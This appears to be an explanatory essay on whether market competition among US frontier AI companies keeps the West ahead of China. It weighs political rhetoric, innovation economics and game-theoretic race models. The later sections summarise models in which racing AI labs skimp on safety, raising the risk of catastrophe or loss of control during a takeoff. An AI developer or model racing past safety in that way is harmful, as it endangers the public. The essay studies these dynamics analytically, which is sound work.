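# Does capitalist competition in AI keep the West ahead? The arguments and the evidence

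## What the dispute is about

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that build them. Most of these companies are American. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI compete for customers, investors and engineers, and each wants to have the best model. Their nearest foreign rivals are Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. In May 2026, the Axios article *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* cited a US Commerce Department analysis that put a leading DeepSeek model about eight months behind the American frontier.

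Politicians and executives in the United States commonly call AI development a race, and they use that idea to argue about economic policy. Some argue that competition between private companies keeps the United States and its allies ahead, and that a government that restrains those companies hands the lead to China. Others argue that unregulated competition makes a few companies and people very rich, lets them bend politics to their interests, and may eventually weaken the country.

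Both sides of the dispute refer to compute and export controls. "Compute" means the chips and computing time that companies use to train and run AI models. In *2028* (2026), Anthropic calls it the most important ingredient of AI development, because models have improved for more than a decade as developers used more of it, and because companies also need it to serve customers once a model is built. American companies design the most capable chips, which gives the US government leverage. "Export controls" are government limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment abroad, and three successive US administrations have used them against China. They are also a form of regulation, and American chipmakers lose a large market because of them.

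### The two arguments, premise by premise

The case for competition has three premises:

1. Rivalry between private companies speeds up the growth of AI capability.
2. Greater capability gives a country more economic, military and diplomatic weight.
3. Restraint, whether by rules, taxes, break-ups or a slower pace, costs more in lost speed than it is worth.

The argument that rivalry speeds up AI development, familiar from other industries, is that a company afraid of losing its customers spends on research that a comfortable company would put off. To the argument that more capable AI brings national influence, Ted Cruz, the Republican senator from Texas who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, has added a point about values. In remarks that the committee published as *We Must Do Both*, he said that the winner's values will find their way into the technology, so a Chinese victory would make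 AI a tool of surveillance. Unlike these arguments, the claim about restraint depends on quantities, namely how many months of delay a given rule would cause, how many months ahead the United States is, and how much harm the rule would prevent. Politicians tend to make the claim without giving any of these numbers.

The case against unregulated competition also has three premises:

1. Rivalry with few binding rules concentrates wealth in a small number of companies and owners.
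2. Concentrated wealth buys political influence.
3. That influence distorts policy and leaves the country weaker, including against its foreign rivals.

Some people who accept the first of these still support markets. In *Competing Values Will Shape US-China AI Race*, Third Way, a centrist think tank close to the Democrats, judged that the American free market has a structural advantage over China's system. In the same passage it warned that AI will concentrate wealth further unless policy deliberately spreads the gains.

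Concentration can also weaken a country without any political misconduct. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up under former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, called the consolidation of the AI industry a threat to American competitiveness because a few large companies were drawing talent away from start-ups and government, and the cost of training large models left new companies with fewer ways to grow. The AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023) emphasizes this warning because it came from a commission that otherwise supported the race with China.

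Critics use the word "corruption" in two senses. Quid pro quo corruption is the exchange of an official act for money or another benefit, and proving it takes evidence of the deal. Regulatory capture means that rules or decisions come to serve the industry they are meant to govern. It can happen without any exchange or lawbreaking, since officials may come from the industry, hope to return to it, or hear mainly from its experts. In *AI Arms Race 2.0*, the AI Now Institute pointed to the industry figures who took policy posts in the second Trump administration, among them Michael Kratsios, who went from the data company Scale AI to the White House science office. Such appointments are consistent with capture but do not prove it, because a government that sincerely wanted faster AI development would also hire people who know the business.

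Someone can believe both that rivalry speeds up AI, which brings national power, and that the same rivalry makes a few people rich enough to steer policy. The two arguments conflict over whether some restraint is worth a loss of speed. It is if the influence of AI companies seriously damages the country, but it may not be if a few months of delay would be decisive.

Each claim calls for its own kind of evidence.

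| Claim | Evidence that can test it | What that evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry speeds up AI capability | Economic theory; past cases of competition, monopoly and public funding; comparisons with China and Europe | Whether older industries resemble one with such high entry costs |
| Capability gives a country weight | Measurements of the American lead and of AI use in each country | How much power a lead of some months confers |
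| Restraint costs more than it is worth | Estimates of what rules, taxes or a slower pace would cost; race models and laboratory games | Whether states behave like players in a game |
| Unregulated rivalry concentrates wealth | Data on wealth, wages and consumer benefit | How much of the change is due to AI, or to missing rules |
| Wealth buys influence | Records of political spending and its results | Whether money changes politicians' views or follows them |
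| Influence distorts policy and weakens the country | Case reports on companies and government decisions | What officials would have decided anyway |

Surveys of experts and the public are relevant to all six claims, but only as a record of what people believe. They are better evidence of how much support a policy has than of what it would do.

### Ownership, rivalry, regulation and size

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from the word "competition", which speakers stretch to cover private ownership, rivalry between firms, the absence of regulation, and sheer size. A market can have some of these without the others. For much of the twentieth century, AT&T's telephone business was capitalist but barely competitive: it was privately owned, enormous and closely regulated, and had almost no rivals. Restaurants are also private, but they are mostly small and compete fiercely under detailed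 health rules.

China complicates the question further, since its large technology companies are mostly private too. The difference Third Way stresses is that the Chinese state is unpredictable. In 2020 the Chinese authorities halted the payments company Ant Group's stock market listing after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised regulators, and the wider crackdown that followed wiped $1.1 trillion off the value of Chinese technology companies. Third Way counts predictable law among America's advantages, and wants Congress to pass AI guardrails partly for that reason. If the group is right, arbitrary power worries investors much more than clear rules made in public.

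Evidence about rivalry therefore does not settle questions about regulation or company size. If historical studies showed that companies innovate more when they have strong competitors, that would be a reason to avoid rules that would drive some AI companies out of the market. It would equally be a reason to block mergers and break up dominant firms.

### How the argument entered politics

A national champion is a large domestic company that a government shields or supports so that it can beat foreign rivals. The idea surfaced in American technology policy partly by accident. On April 10, 2018, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified to Congress after a leak of users' data, and a news photographer took a picture of the notes he had left on the table. Bloomberg Law's *How Zuckerberg Planned to Rebut Questions About Facebook Breakup* (2018) quotes the reply he had prepared in case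 someone raised a break-up: "U.S. tech companies key asset for America; break up strengthens Chinese companies." He was milder in his spoken testimony. When a senator asked whether he could have started Facebook in China, he replied that China had some very strong internet companies, and then described them as a strategic and competitive threat, according to Quartz's *Zuckerberg's talking points*.

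The line in the notes is a defence of large companies. Two years later, Zuckerberg (2020) instead told a House antitrust panel that intense competition pushed Facebook to experiment and to spend about $10 billion a year on research, for fear of falling behind. Both accounts may be true. But if pressure from rivals makes Facebook innovate, a break-up that creates more rivals should not slow American technology down, unless research needs a very large company for some separate reason. The notes contain no such reason. Zuckerberg also had an obvious interest in both answers, since his company's size was at issue each time.

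Others took up the argument. In 2019 Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, remarked that nobody was going to break up the Chinese companies. In 2021 the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook, published a paper against a package of antitrust bills in Congress. The paper made the checkable claim that limits on mergers would bind American companies but not their foreign rivals. Twelve former security officials followed with a similar letter, and a Politico investigation found that all twelve had ties to organisations linked to or funded by the large technology companies. In July 2021 the Biden administration had taken the opposite position, in an executive order that treated more competition at home as the right answer to foreign monopolies.

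By 2025 the dispute had moved from breaking up companies to regulating AI. On May 8 Cruz held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025) described its purpose as examining how removing regulatory barriers could speed innovation and secure American dominance, which assumed that removing them would help. In his opening statement, printed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), Cruz asked senators to choose between America's "entrepreneurial freedom" and the "command and control policies of Europe". As evidence, he cited the internet of the 1990s, when Congress passed the Telecommunications Act of 1996 and barred new internet taxes, and investment and productivity soared. He also cited Europe, whose economy was about the size of America's in 1993, while America's is now more than 50 percent larger.

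Neither example supports Cruz's argument as strongly as he suggested. The 1996 Act removed many regulations, but it also used regulation to promote competition, by requiring local telephone monopolies to open their networks to competitors. Cruz attributed America's faster growth than Europe's to both technology and the shale boom, and the shale boom has little to do with how a government treats software. In his statement, he did not estimate how much any particular AI rule would slow development.

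The senior Democrat on the committee, Maria Cantwell, did not dispute that there was a race. She said she was "all for winning" and asked for public research money, technical standards and chip subsidies to do it. The executives who testified were closer to Cruz's position. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for a "light-touch regulatory framework" and help for AI infrastructure, as PYMNTS reported in *Tech Leaders Urge Congress for 'Light-Touch' AI Regulations*. The US Chamber of Commerce, the main business lobby, endorsed Cruz's remarks the same day.

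Cruz's position became the administration's two months later. In *America's AI Action Plan*, the White House said the country was in a race for "global dominance" and promised conditions for private-sector-led innovation to flourish. The full text, which AGORA, a database of AI laws, reproduces as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), calls for a private sector "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape". It tells agencies to consider a state's AI rules when they award funding. It also orders a review of every investigation that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, began under the previous administration, to check whether any unduly burdened AI innovation.

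The plan also calls for public datasets, state support for research computing, federal work on model evaluation and tighter enforcement of export controls. It would deregulate AI companies while the government helps them in other ways, and in that respect it resembles the older policy of backing national champions more than it resembles free competition.

### Does race talk serve to fend off regulation?

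The AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of the large technology companies, says that talk of a race with China has helped those companies. Its 2023 paper follows the race argument through three fields: antitrust, data privacy, and government funding for AI. On antitrust and privacy, industry figures warned that restrictions would set American companies back against China. Zuckerberg said this in 2018 about rules on consent for facial recognition, and a Chamber of Commerce official said it in 2022 about a federal privacy bill. On funding, the race served as an argument for more government support of AI development. AI Now adds that China was not unregulated, since Beijing was passing data protection laws and fining Alibaba and Tencent at the time. It also notes that praise for free enterprise fits awkwardly with demands for state aid. According to AI Now, by 2025 race talk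 had brought the companies subsidies as well as relief from rules, and had made them look too strategically important to fail.

This charge is serious and partly right. Companies have used the same warning against rules that have little in common, from merger limits to consent for face scans, which suggests that they did not base it on an assessment of each rule's effects. But people's motives for making an argument do not determine whether it is true. The charge also fits export controls badly. AI Now itself reports that Nvidia and Oracle were deeply unhappy with controls that closed off a large market, so concern about China has sometimes cost American companies a good deal of money. Companies also sometimes support rules. In May 2026, according to Axios, OpenAI and Anthropic both backed an Illinois bill that would require safety reports from AI developers.

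A later opinion article on the progressive site Common Dreams, *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* (autumn 2026), makes the argument more bluntly. It calls the Chinese threat a performance that executives and officials put on to justify an unpopular technology. Its evidence is mostly polling on how Americans feel about AI. These polls may explain why someone would want to invoke China, but they don't measure what China can do.

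Among those who think the race is real, Anthropic has made the fullest case. Any profit it gains from warning of the danger doesn't determine whether the danger exists. Anthropic wrote that the Chinese military already buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models, to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyber attacks. It also argued that authoritarian governments have always needed large numbers of people to watch and punish the rest, and that capable AI could remove that need. It gave the example of its own Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, Anthropic argued, the Chinese government would have had first use of it against American infrastructure.

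Anthropic is an interested party because it competes with the Chinese companies that tighter controls would hold back. It also accuses them of copying American models by training on their output. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in the newsletter ChinAI, called the company's policy writing dogmatic and more confident than its facts allow. Even at face value, Anthropic's paper does not support leaving companies alone. It attributes the American advantage in compute both to the inventiveness of chip companies in the United States and allied countries and to government controls on what those companies may sell.

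Anthropic also describes a continuing contest with no finish line. The contest has four fronts: the quality of models, their adoption at home, their spread abroad, and what Anthropic calls resilience, the ability to keep political stability and good policymaking through the economic upheaval. Anthropic left resilience largely undiscussed, and the critics' argument is mostly about it. If AI fortunes turn into political influence and voters stop trusting the resulting rules, the United States could have the best models in the world and still lose ground to China on a front that Anthropic itself counts.

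## What economic theory says about rivalry and innovation

Economists have disagreed since the 1940s about whether companies innovate more when they face strong competitors. The first premise of the case for competition in AI depends on the answer. Fear of rivals may push a company to spend on research, but it has less reason to do so if those rivals can copy each improvement and sell it for less.

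### Schumpeter's prize and Arrow's reply

In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1950, first published in 1942), the economist Joseph Schumpeter argued that the prospect of monopoly profit pays for innovation. He described capitalism as "creative destruction", in which new products and methods keep ruining old businesses. He thought competition from better technology mattered far more than competition from another seller of the same goods. But new technology costs money long before it earns any, and a company will spend that money only if it expects to charge more than its costs for a while afterwards. If everyone could enter a new field at once, the price would fall to the cost of production and the pioneer would never recover what it spent on research.

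Schumpeter also explained why many companies chase a prize that few can win. Capitalism gives a few winners far more than their effort required, and these rewards attract many people who overrate their own chances. By his account, about half of American corporations in the prosperous 1920s lost money, broke even, or earned too little to have justified the investment. He added that some very large projects would never start unless their backers knew that heavy capital needs would keep competitors away for a time. Investors who fund expensive AI models today in the hope of a dominant position later are in a similar position.

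One of Schumpeter's examples was the Aluminum Company of America, the country's only seller of the metal. Between 1890 and 1929, the price of its basic product fell to about 12 percent of its starting level, while output rose from 30 tons to 103,400 tons. The example shows that a single seller can innovate, but not that several sellers would have done worse. Schumpeter opposed indiscriminate trust-busting, but he also thought that a cartel system covering the whole economy might sabotage all progress, and he wrote that his argument was not a case against state regulation.

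Kenneth Arrow argued in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) that a monopolist has less incentive to invent than an outsider who licenses the same invention to a competitive industry. The monopolist already earns a profit, so it gains only the increase in profit from an invention. The outsider has no earlier profit to lose and gains the whole return. Economists call this the replacement effect, because the monopolist's new product replaces its own old one.

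Suppose, for example, that a product costs 60 to make and that the number of units customers buy is 100 minus the price. A monopolist would charge 80, sell 20 units and earn 400. If an invention cut the cost to 50, the monopolist would charge 75, sell 25 units and earn 625, a gain of 225. In a competitive industry, the price is 60 before the invention and customers buy 40 units, so an outside inventor can charge the producers a royalty of 10 a unit and collect 400. Arrow proved that the outside inventor gains more than the monopolist whatever the size of the cost saving.

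Arrow's proof assumes that the inventor can collect a royalty from everyone who uses the invention. He conceded that a monopolist may find it easier to keep the value of its inventions to itself, which is close to Schumpeter's point. He also considered a temporary monopoly, which newcomers with better inventions can break, closer to competition than to monopoly. So he and Schumpeter disagree less than their reputations suggest. Both would expect trouble from a dominant company that nobody can challenge and from a market where copying is free and instant.

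Arrow expected private companies to spend too little on research even in a competitive market, because inventors cannot collect all the benefits of their work, least of all from basic research. He wanted governments or other non-profit bodies to make up the difference. His paper supports Senator Cantwell's request for public research money at the 2025 hearing better than it supports Senator Cruz's request for fewer rules.

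### The inverted U

*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) combines both effects in one model. In each industry, two companies improve their technology in steps. At any moment they are either level or one step apart, and each decides how much effort to put into the next step. Competition matters mainly when they are level, because companies with equally good products can either keep prices high together or undercut each other.

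Suppose a new AI model costs 10 to build. A company in the lead earns 30, and the company behind it earns nothing. Whether building the model is worthwhile then depends on what each company earns when the two are level.

| | Soft competition | Fierce competition |
|---|---|---|
| Each company earns when level | 12 | 2 |
| Gain from breaking the tie | 30 − 12 = 18 | 30 − 2 = 28 |
| Gain from catching up | 12 − 0 = 12 | 2 − 0 = 2 |
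| Does catching up repay the cost of 10? | Yes | No |

Under soft competition, pulling ahead and catching up are both profitable, so one company pulls ahead, the other catches up, and the contest starts again. Under fierce competition, a company level with its rival has a much stronger reason to pull ahead, since its gain after costs rises from 8 to 18 and it would pay extra to finish sooner. But a company that falls behind stays there, because catching up would cost 10 and earn only 2. Catching up becomes unprofitable once level companies earn less than 10.

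Competition strengthens the motive to break a tie, which Aghion and colleagues call the escape-competition effect, and weakens the motive to catch up, which they call the Schumpeterian effect. Which effect is larger overall depends on how often rivals are level, and competition changes that too. Where competition is weak, rivals stay level for long periods because neither has much reason to pull ahead, so more competition leads to more innovation. Where it is already intense, ties break quickly and most industries consist of a leader and a discouraged follower, so more competition mainly discourages the follower further. Innovation therefore first rises with competition and then falls, forming an upside-down U on a graph.

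The model gives exact formulas for the effort of a level company (n₀) and of a follower (n₋₁):

n₀ = √(h² + 2Δπ₁) − h

n₋₁ = √(h² + n₀² + 2π₁) − h − n₀

Here π₁ is the leader's profit, and h is the rate at which a follower catches up by copying for free, without doing research. Δ measures competition as the share of the leader's profit that a company gains by breaking a tie. In the table, Δ is 18/30 (0.6) under soft competition and 28/30 (0.93) under fierce competition.

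With the leader's profit set to 1 and the copying rate to 0.3, moving from soft to fierce competition raises the effort of a company level with its rival by about 31 percent and cuts a follower's by about 22 percent. Industries then spend three quarters of their time with one company ahead, up from two thirds. These effects nearly cancel, so overall innovation slows by only about 3 percent. The copying rate matters at least as much as competition. Below a rate of about 0.2, more competition slows innovation over the model's whole range, and above about 0.66 it speeds innovation over the whole range. The paper's general conclusion is that where copying keeps companies close together, innovation peaks at a higher level of competition.

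### Tests of the curve

The paper tests its model on 311 companies listed on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries, between 1973 and 1994. It measures innovation by patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited. It measures competition by profit margins after the cost of capital, where lower margins mean more competition. Innovation follows an inverted U as competition rises, with its peak near the middle industry, at a margin of about 5 percent of sales. The fitted curve is steeper than the one in the numerical example above. On the published coefficients, an industry with a margin of 10 percent produces about 36 percent fewer weighted patents than one at the peak, and an industry with a margin of 2 percent about 20 percent fewer.

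Patents can also affect competition, because a successful inventor may drive out its rivals. To separate cause from effect, the study used policy changes that had little to do with any industry's inventiveness: the Thatcher government's privatisations, the European single market, and rulings by the British competition authority. The result barely changed. With research spending in place of patents, the curve kept its shape, but the sample was much smaller and the result was not statistically significant.

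In *Reconsidering of "Competition and Innovation"*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2025) reanalysed the paper's data after two of its authors won the Nobel prize in economics. He found that the inverted U held up but was sensitive to the assumption that all industries follow the same curve. In an earlier draft, he also raised major concerns about using patent trends to measure innovation.

Tests on American companies agree less well. Hashmi (2013), in *Competition and Innovation*, found a mildly negative relationship between competition and innovation among listed American manufacturers. He suggested a reason that fits the original theory. Competition discourages innovation more when companies are less closely matched, and his data confirmed that American industries were less neck-and-neck than British ones. He also allowed that differences in the data and samples might explain why the American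 and British results differ. *Competition & Innovation (2014)*, a study of American manufacturing over more than two decades, found no sign in either patents or productivity growth that competition holds innovation back or that monopoly power promotes it.

The two American studies disagree even about the direction of the effect. The inverted U is still a good explanation of why the effect could vary between industries, but a curve for British manufacturers is not a reliable guide to the best level of competition for AI. The best AI companies also keep much of their work secret, and patent counts don't include it.

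### What it costs to build and to copy an AI model

The fullest application of this kind of economics to AI is Korinek and Vipra's *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024). Their argument starts from the fixed cost of training a large model, which a company pays once however many customers it serves. They cite an estimate of $130 million for the compute Google used to train Gemini Ultra in 2023, and spending on compute for the leading models had been tripling each year. Running a model is cheap by comparison. At the time of their paper, OpenAI charged about $1 for 100,000 tokens (short pieces of words) of GPT-4o output, which was probably close to its own cost.

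High fixed costs and low running costs create economies of scale. A training bill of $130 million comes to $130 per customer for a company with a million customers, and $1.30 for one with a hundred million. There are also economies of scope, because a company can train one model to edit text, check code and plan holidays, then sell it in many industries.

Once a model exists, another copy costs almost nothing. If its developer publishes the trained parameters, anyone can run them, as with Meta's Llama models. Meta could afford this because it earns its money from advertising, and Korinek and Vipra remark that competition had pushed the price of Meta's model to zero. Rivals can also copy a closed model in part by training on its output, which Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of doing. In the inverted-U model, both practices raise the copying rate.

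These conditions make it hard to recover the cost of training. In late 2024 the leading companies' prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Economists call this Bertrand competition, in which sellers of near-identical products undercut each other until the price falls to the cost of serving one more customer. That leaves nothing to pay for training, so the companies depend on investors who expect larger profits later. Korinek and Vipra compare this with the early years of online platforms, when many companies lost money for years until a few survivors earned monopoly profits, a process they call tipping.

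Some of the forces that tipped those markets are weaker in AI. People join a social network because their friends are there, but one ChatGPT user gains little when another signs up. User data helps improve models but isn't the main source of better quality. But customers are slow to switch, and training costs were rising so fast that a market of a given size could support fewer and fewer companies. Demand was also growing, and Korinek and Vipra could not say whether costs or demand would grow faster.

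Unlike online platforms, AI models help to write the code for their successors, so a company with the best internal model may improve faster than its competitors and pull steadily further ahead. If that happens, the theory of evenly matched companies no longer applies, because one company will be several steps in front and the rest will have little hope of catching it. Whether it happens depends on how quickly further progress gets harder.

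### Which side of the curve the frontier companies are on

Profit margins would put the frontier companies on the falling side of the curve, where more competition reduces innovation. In the 2005 study, innovation peaked at a margin of about 5 percent, and companies whose prices barely cover running costs have a negative margin after training costs. But margins are a poor guide in a young industry, where companies accept losses now to win a large market later, so current profits understate the gains they are competing for.

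The distance between companies is more informative, and in 2024 it was small. On a popular leaderboard where people compare two models' answers, OpenAI's best model had about a 55 percent chance of beating Google's and a 58 percent chance of beating Anthropic's, which ranked fourth. Sixteen laboratories had passed the original GPT-4, which had been well ahead of every other model a little over a year earlier. OpenAI behaved like a company trying to escape a tie. It released seven updates in less than 20 months, several of them shortly after a competitor had taken first place, and cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92 percent.

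For some trailing companies, catching up seems to have stopped being worth the money. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, a start-up, and paid $650 million in a licensing deal. Amazon and Google made similar arrangements with Adept and Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of competing was an important reason for these deals. Elon Musk's xAI is a counterexample, since it reached third place within 17 months of its founding, but few newcomers have as much money as xAI.

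The few leading companies were most likely on the rising side of the curve and smaller developers on the falling side. If so, a merger between two leaders would probably slow progress, while a price war would mostly hurt the smaller developers. This inference is based on one moment in a fast-moving market, and it would change if one company pulled far ahead.

Rivalry also encourages secrecy, an effect that the inverted U leaves out. Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, most laboratories published their findings on model design quite freely, but competition has since ended that practice. Arrow had warned about this problem in general terms. Information is the main raw material of further research, so companies that hide their results make everyone's research less efficient, including research in their own country. Korinek and Vipra add that competitors may cut corners on safety to get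 ahead.

### What a foreign rival adds

A company with no domestic competitors may still face foreign ones. Schumpeter wrote that the kind of competition he had in mind "disciplines before it attacks", and that a businessman can feel its pressure even when he is alone in his field. Aghion and colleagues avoided measures of domestic market share because many British companies sold in international markets, so figures for Britain alone could be extremely misleading.

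Suppose, as in the table, that one American company has the market to itself and earns 30, and that a Chinese company could catch up. Under soft competition, the American company would lose 18 and the Chinese company would gain 12. Under fierce competition, the loss would be 28 and the gain 2. In both cases the leader has more to lose than its challenger has to gain, so even a monopolist has good reason to keep investing while a foreign rival is close. This is an argument for national champions, and it weakens the claim that American AI needs many American competitors.

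Foreign competition pushes a national champion to innovate only if the foreign company can take its customers. A government that protects its champion by keeping foreign products out also removes that pressure. The champion would then be in the position of Arrow's monopolist, with little to gain from replacing its own product.

Chinese companies also do not depend on commercial reward alone. In the fierce case, a private follower would give up because the model costs 10 and earns 2, but a government that wants the model for military or political reasons can pay the other 8. Korinek and Vipra report that China's latest state-backed chip fund was worth $47.5 billion. Fierce competition between American companies might therefore discourage an American start-up, but it is unlikely to discourage Chinese development. If the Chinese company then gives its model away, it lowers the prices American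 companies can charge, and those in second or third place have the least profit to spare.

Hashmi's study used changes in exchange rates to isolate the effect of competition. These changes make foreign goods cheaper or more expensive for American buyers, so the mildly negative result comes largely from foreign competition. Applying this manufacturing finding to AI is a stretch, but the result counts against any confident claim that foreign rivals make American companies more inventive.

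### What the models leave to measurement

The inverted-U theory describes how fast an industry advances, so it doesn't directly address the political argument about which country is ahead. Aghion and colleagues showed that fiercer competition widens the average gap between leader and follower. But the two companies in their model start out identical, so the model gives no reason to expect the leader to be American. Any such reason would have to come from outside the model, such as better access to chips, more skilled engineers or more capital.

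The theory gives no single answer about regulation either. Suppose a safety rule raises the cost of building a model by 3, to 13. Under soft competition, a firm would still build a model to break a tie, which is worth 18, but not to catch up, which is worth only 12. The leaders would keep building while some of their pursuers stopped, and over time that could weaken the pressure on the leaders. Korinek and Vipra have the same worry about the documentation that the European Union's AI Act requires, which may burden start-ups most. If the rule exempted smaller developers, or added 1 instead of 3, every decision in the example would stay the same.

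The direction of these results depends on numbers that can't be derived from theory: how much profit evenly matched companies make after training costs, how many months and how much money a follower needs to copy a leader, whether training costs are growing faster than sales, and how many customers would switch to a Chinese model.

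## Models and laboratory games of a race with shared risks

In the inverted-U model, a company can lose money by moving too slowly, but there are no accidents, so haste cannot hurt anyone. Other researchers have built models in which haste raises the chance of a disaster that harms every competitor, including the winner. These models bear on the third premise of the case for competition, that the harm from restraint outweighs its benefits.

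### A race between two firms

Suppose two firms compete for a prize worth 100, and each can be careful or fast. If both are careful, each wins half the time and the risk of a disaster is 2 percent. If only one is fast, it wins 70 percent of the time and the risk rises to 6 percent. If both are fast, each again wins half the time, but the risk is 10 percent. A disaster destroys the prize and costs each firm a further 100.

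Two careful firms can expect 0.98 × 50 − 0.02 × 100 = 47 each. The same calculation gives the other payoffs.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is careful | 47 | 22.2 |
| Firm is fast | 59.8 | 35 |

A firm does better by being fast whether its rival is slow (59.8 against 47) or fast (35 against 22.2). So both race, and each ends up with 35 when both could have had 47 by being slow. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A firm gains by being fast because it takes winning chances from its rival, which also bears half the damage from the added risk. When both speed up, neither gains an advantage, but the extra risk remains.

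If each firm loses 1,000 in a disaster instead of 100, the result reverses, and care is better than speed whatever the rival does. A firm can expect 29 from care and 5.8 from speed against a careful rival, and −31.8 and −55 against a fast one. Care becomes the better choice once the loss exceeds 420, the point at which the four percentage points of risk added by speed cancel out the 16.8 it adds to a firm's expected winnings. Self-interest can therefore stop a race if each firm expects to lose enough in a disaster.

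The switching point also depends on how the firms' risks combine. In the example, each fast firm adds four percentage points of risk. But one fast firm might create most of the risk alone, so that a second adds little.

| Disaster risk when only one firm is fast | Loss above which care pays if the rival is careful | Loss above which care pays if the rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 420 | 420 |
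| 8% | 257 | 870 |
| 10% | 175 | No loss is large enough |

With an 8 percent risk and a loss of 500, each firm wants to be careful if the other is careful and fast if the other is fast, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other. With a 10 percent risk, a firm whose rival is already fast cannot make anyone safer by slowing down, so being fast is worth 18 more to it than being careful, whatever the size of the disaster. Much of the disagreement between the published models is about whether slowing down reduces the risk when a rival is already fast.

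### One choice or many

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) started this line of work with *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, safety precautions slow a team down, and teams skimp on them because they want to finish first. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the 2016 model's less obvious results, that a disaster becomes more likely when teams know too much about their rivals' progress.

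Each team in that model chooses only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead lets two firms change speed at any moment. Each firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed rate that is slower than the firms' top speed. A disaster can happen only while the more capable firm is above the threshold, and it would end both firms' profits for good.

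Suppose two evenly matched firms each increase their profits by 10 percent a year when both race, and safety advances at 40 percent of their top speed. If both slow down to match safety, their profits grow by 4 percent a year and they run no risk. Racing adds six points of growth, so both firms are better off slowing down if racing carries a steady disaster risk of more than about 6 percent a year.

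Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only stable outcome when the risk is low, and pacing is the only one when it is high. At intermediate levels, both are stable. A firm that pauses while its rival races gives up profit, and the danger continues because it depends on whichever firm is ahead. Faster safety research and more patient firms favour pacing, but a race remains possible even when safety research moves almost as fast as the firms.

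Fudenberg and Koh's conclusion about information is almost the opposite of the 2016 model's. If firms can hide new capabilities until they release them, a firm that abandons pacing can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so pacing is harder to sustain. The conclusions probably differ because teams in the 2016 model choose once and can use news about a rival only to decide how much safety to give up, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond at any time and so can use the news to deter cheating.

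The paper appeared soon after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up. It shows that profit-seeking firms could do this without government intervention if a disaster would cost them enough of their own future profits, the only loss they face in the model. Firms that also cared about harm to the public would slow down more readily.

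### How much of the haste comes from rivalry

Having more AI developers may carry a risk, although competition policy usually treats an additional competitor as a gain. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) assumes a fixed pool of resources, so a new developer brings no additional chips. According to Gan's summary in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the paper finds that splitting an industry among more developers shifts its resources toward speed. Gan assumes that each laboratory has its own compute and that the total risk at a given speed does not depend on the number of laboratories. He still finds that each laboratory races harder when there are more of them.

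Gan's model covers a "takeoff", the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that outperforms the best human scientists in every field. Three laboratories each choose how much of their compute to spend on making models more capable, while safety research gets a fixed 5 percent. Slower development gives safety research more time. Each laboratory has to decide how much one more month of delay must reduce the cumulative risk to be worth accepting.

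Under a common rule that binds all three laboratories, the requirement is 0.25 percent, which only makes up for receiving the rewards a month later. A laboratory that chooses for itself requires 8.3 percent. It counts only a third of the danger it creates, which adds 0.50 percentage points. The other 7.5 points come from the contest for commercial leadership, because a laboratory that arrives earlier is more likely to win customers from the others.

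| Gan's scenario | Compute spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three laboratories, no reward for being early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two laboratories race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five laboratories race | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

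These figures illustrate the argument and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing laboratories spend half their compute on capability and then set the strength of the commercial contest to produce that result, so the contest was bound to look important. The contest's share of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule also depends on the order of the calculation. It is about 91 percent if Gan removes the contest first, and about 39 percent if he first makes each laboratory count all the danger it creates. The average is 65 percent, which falls to 44 percent if the initial chance of catastrophe is 25 percent instead of 75.

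The direction of Gan's results is more credible than their size. A laboratory that slows down alone achieves much less than a rule that slows every laboratory, because its rivals only partly match its slowdown. Safety audits, such as those in the White House Accord that six companies signed in September 2026, do not slow the race in the model because they do not limit how fast each laboratory goes. Higher spending on safety lowers the risk, but the laboratories offset part of the gain by racing faster.

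### When states hold back

Models of rival states often start from the prisoner's dilemma, but in some of them mutual restraint can be stable. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) describes one such model, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which two equal players race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all human cognitive tasks. Restraint becomes stable once the expected harm from losing control of that AI exceeds the advantage of being first.

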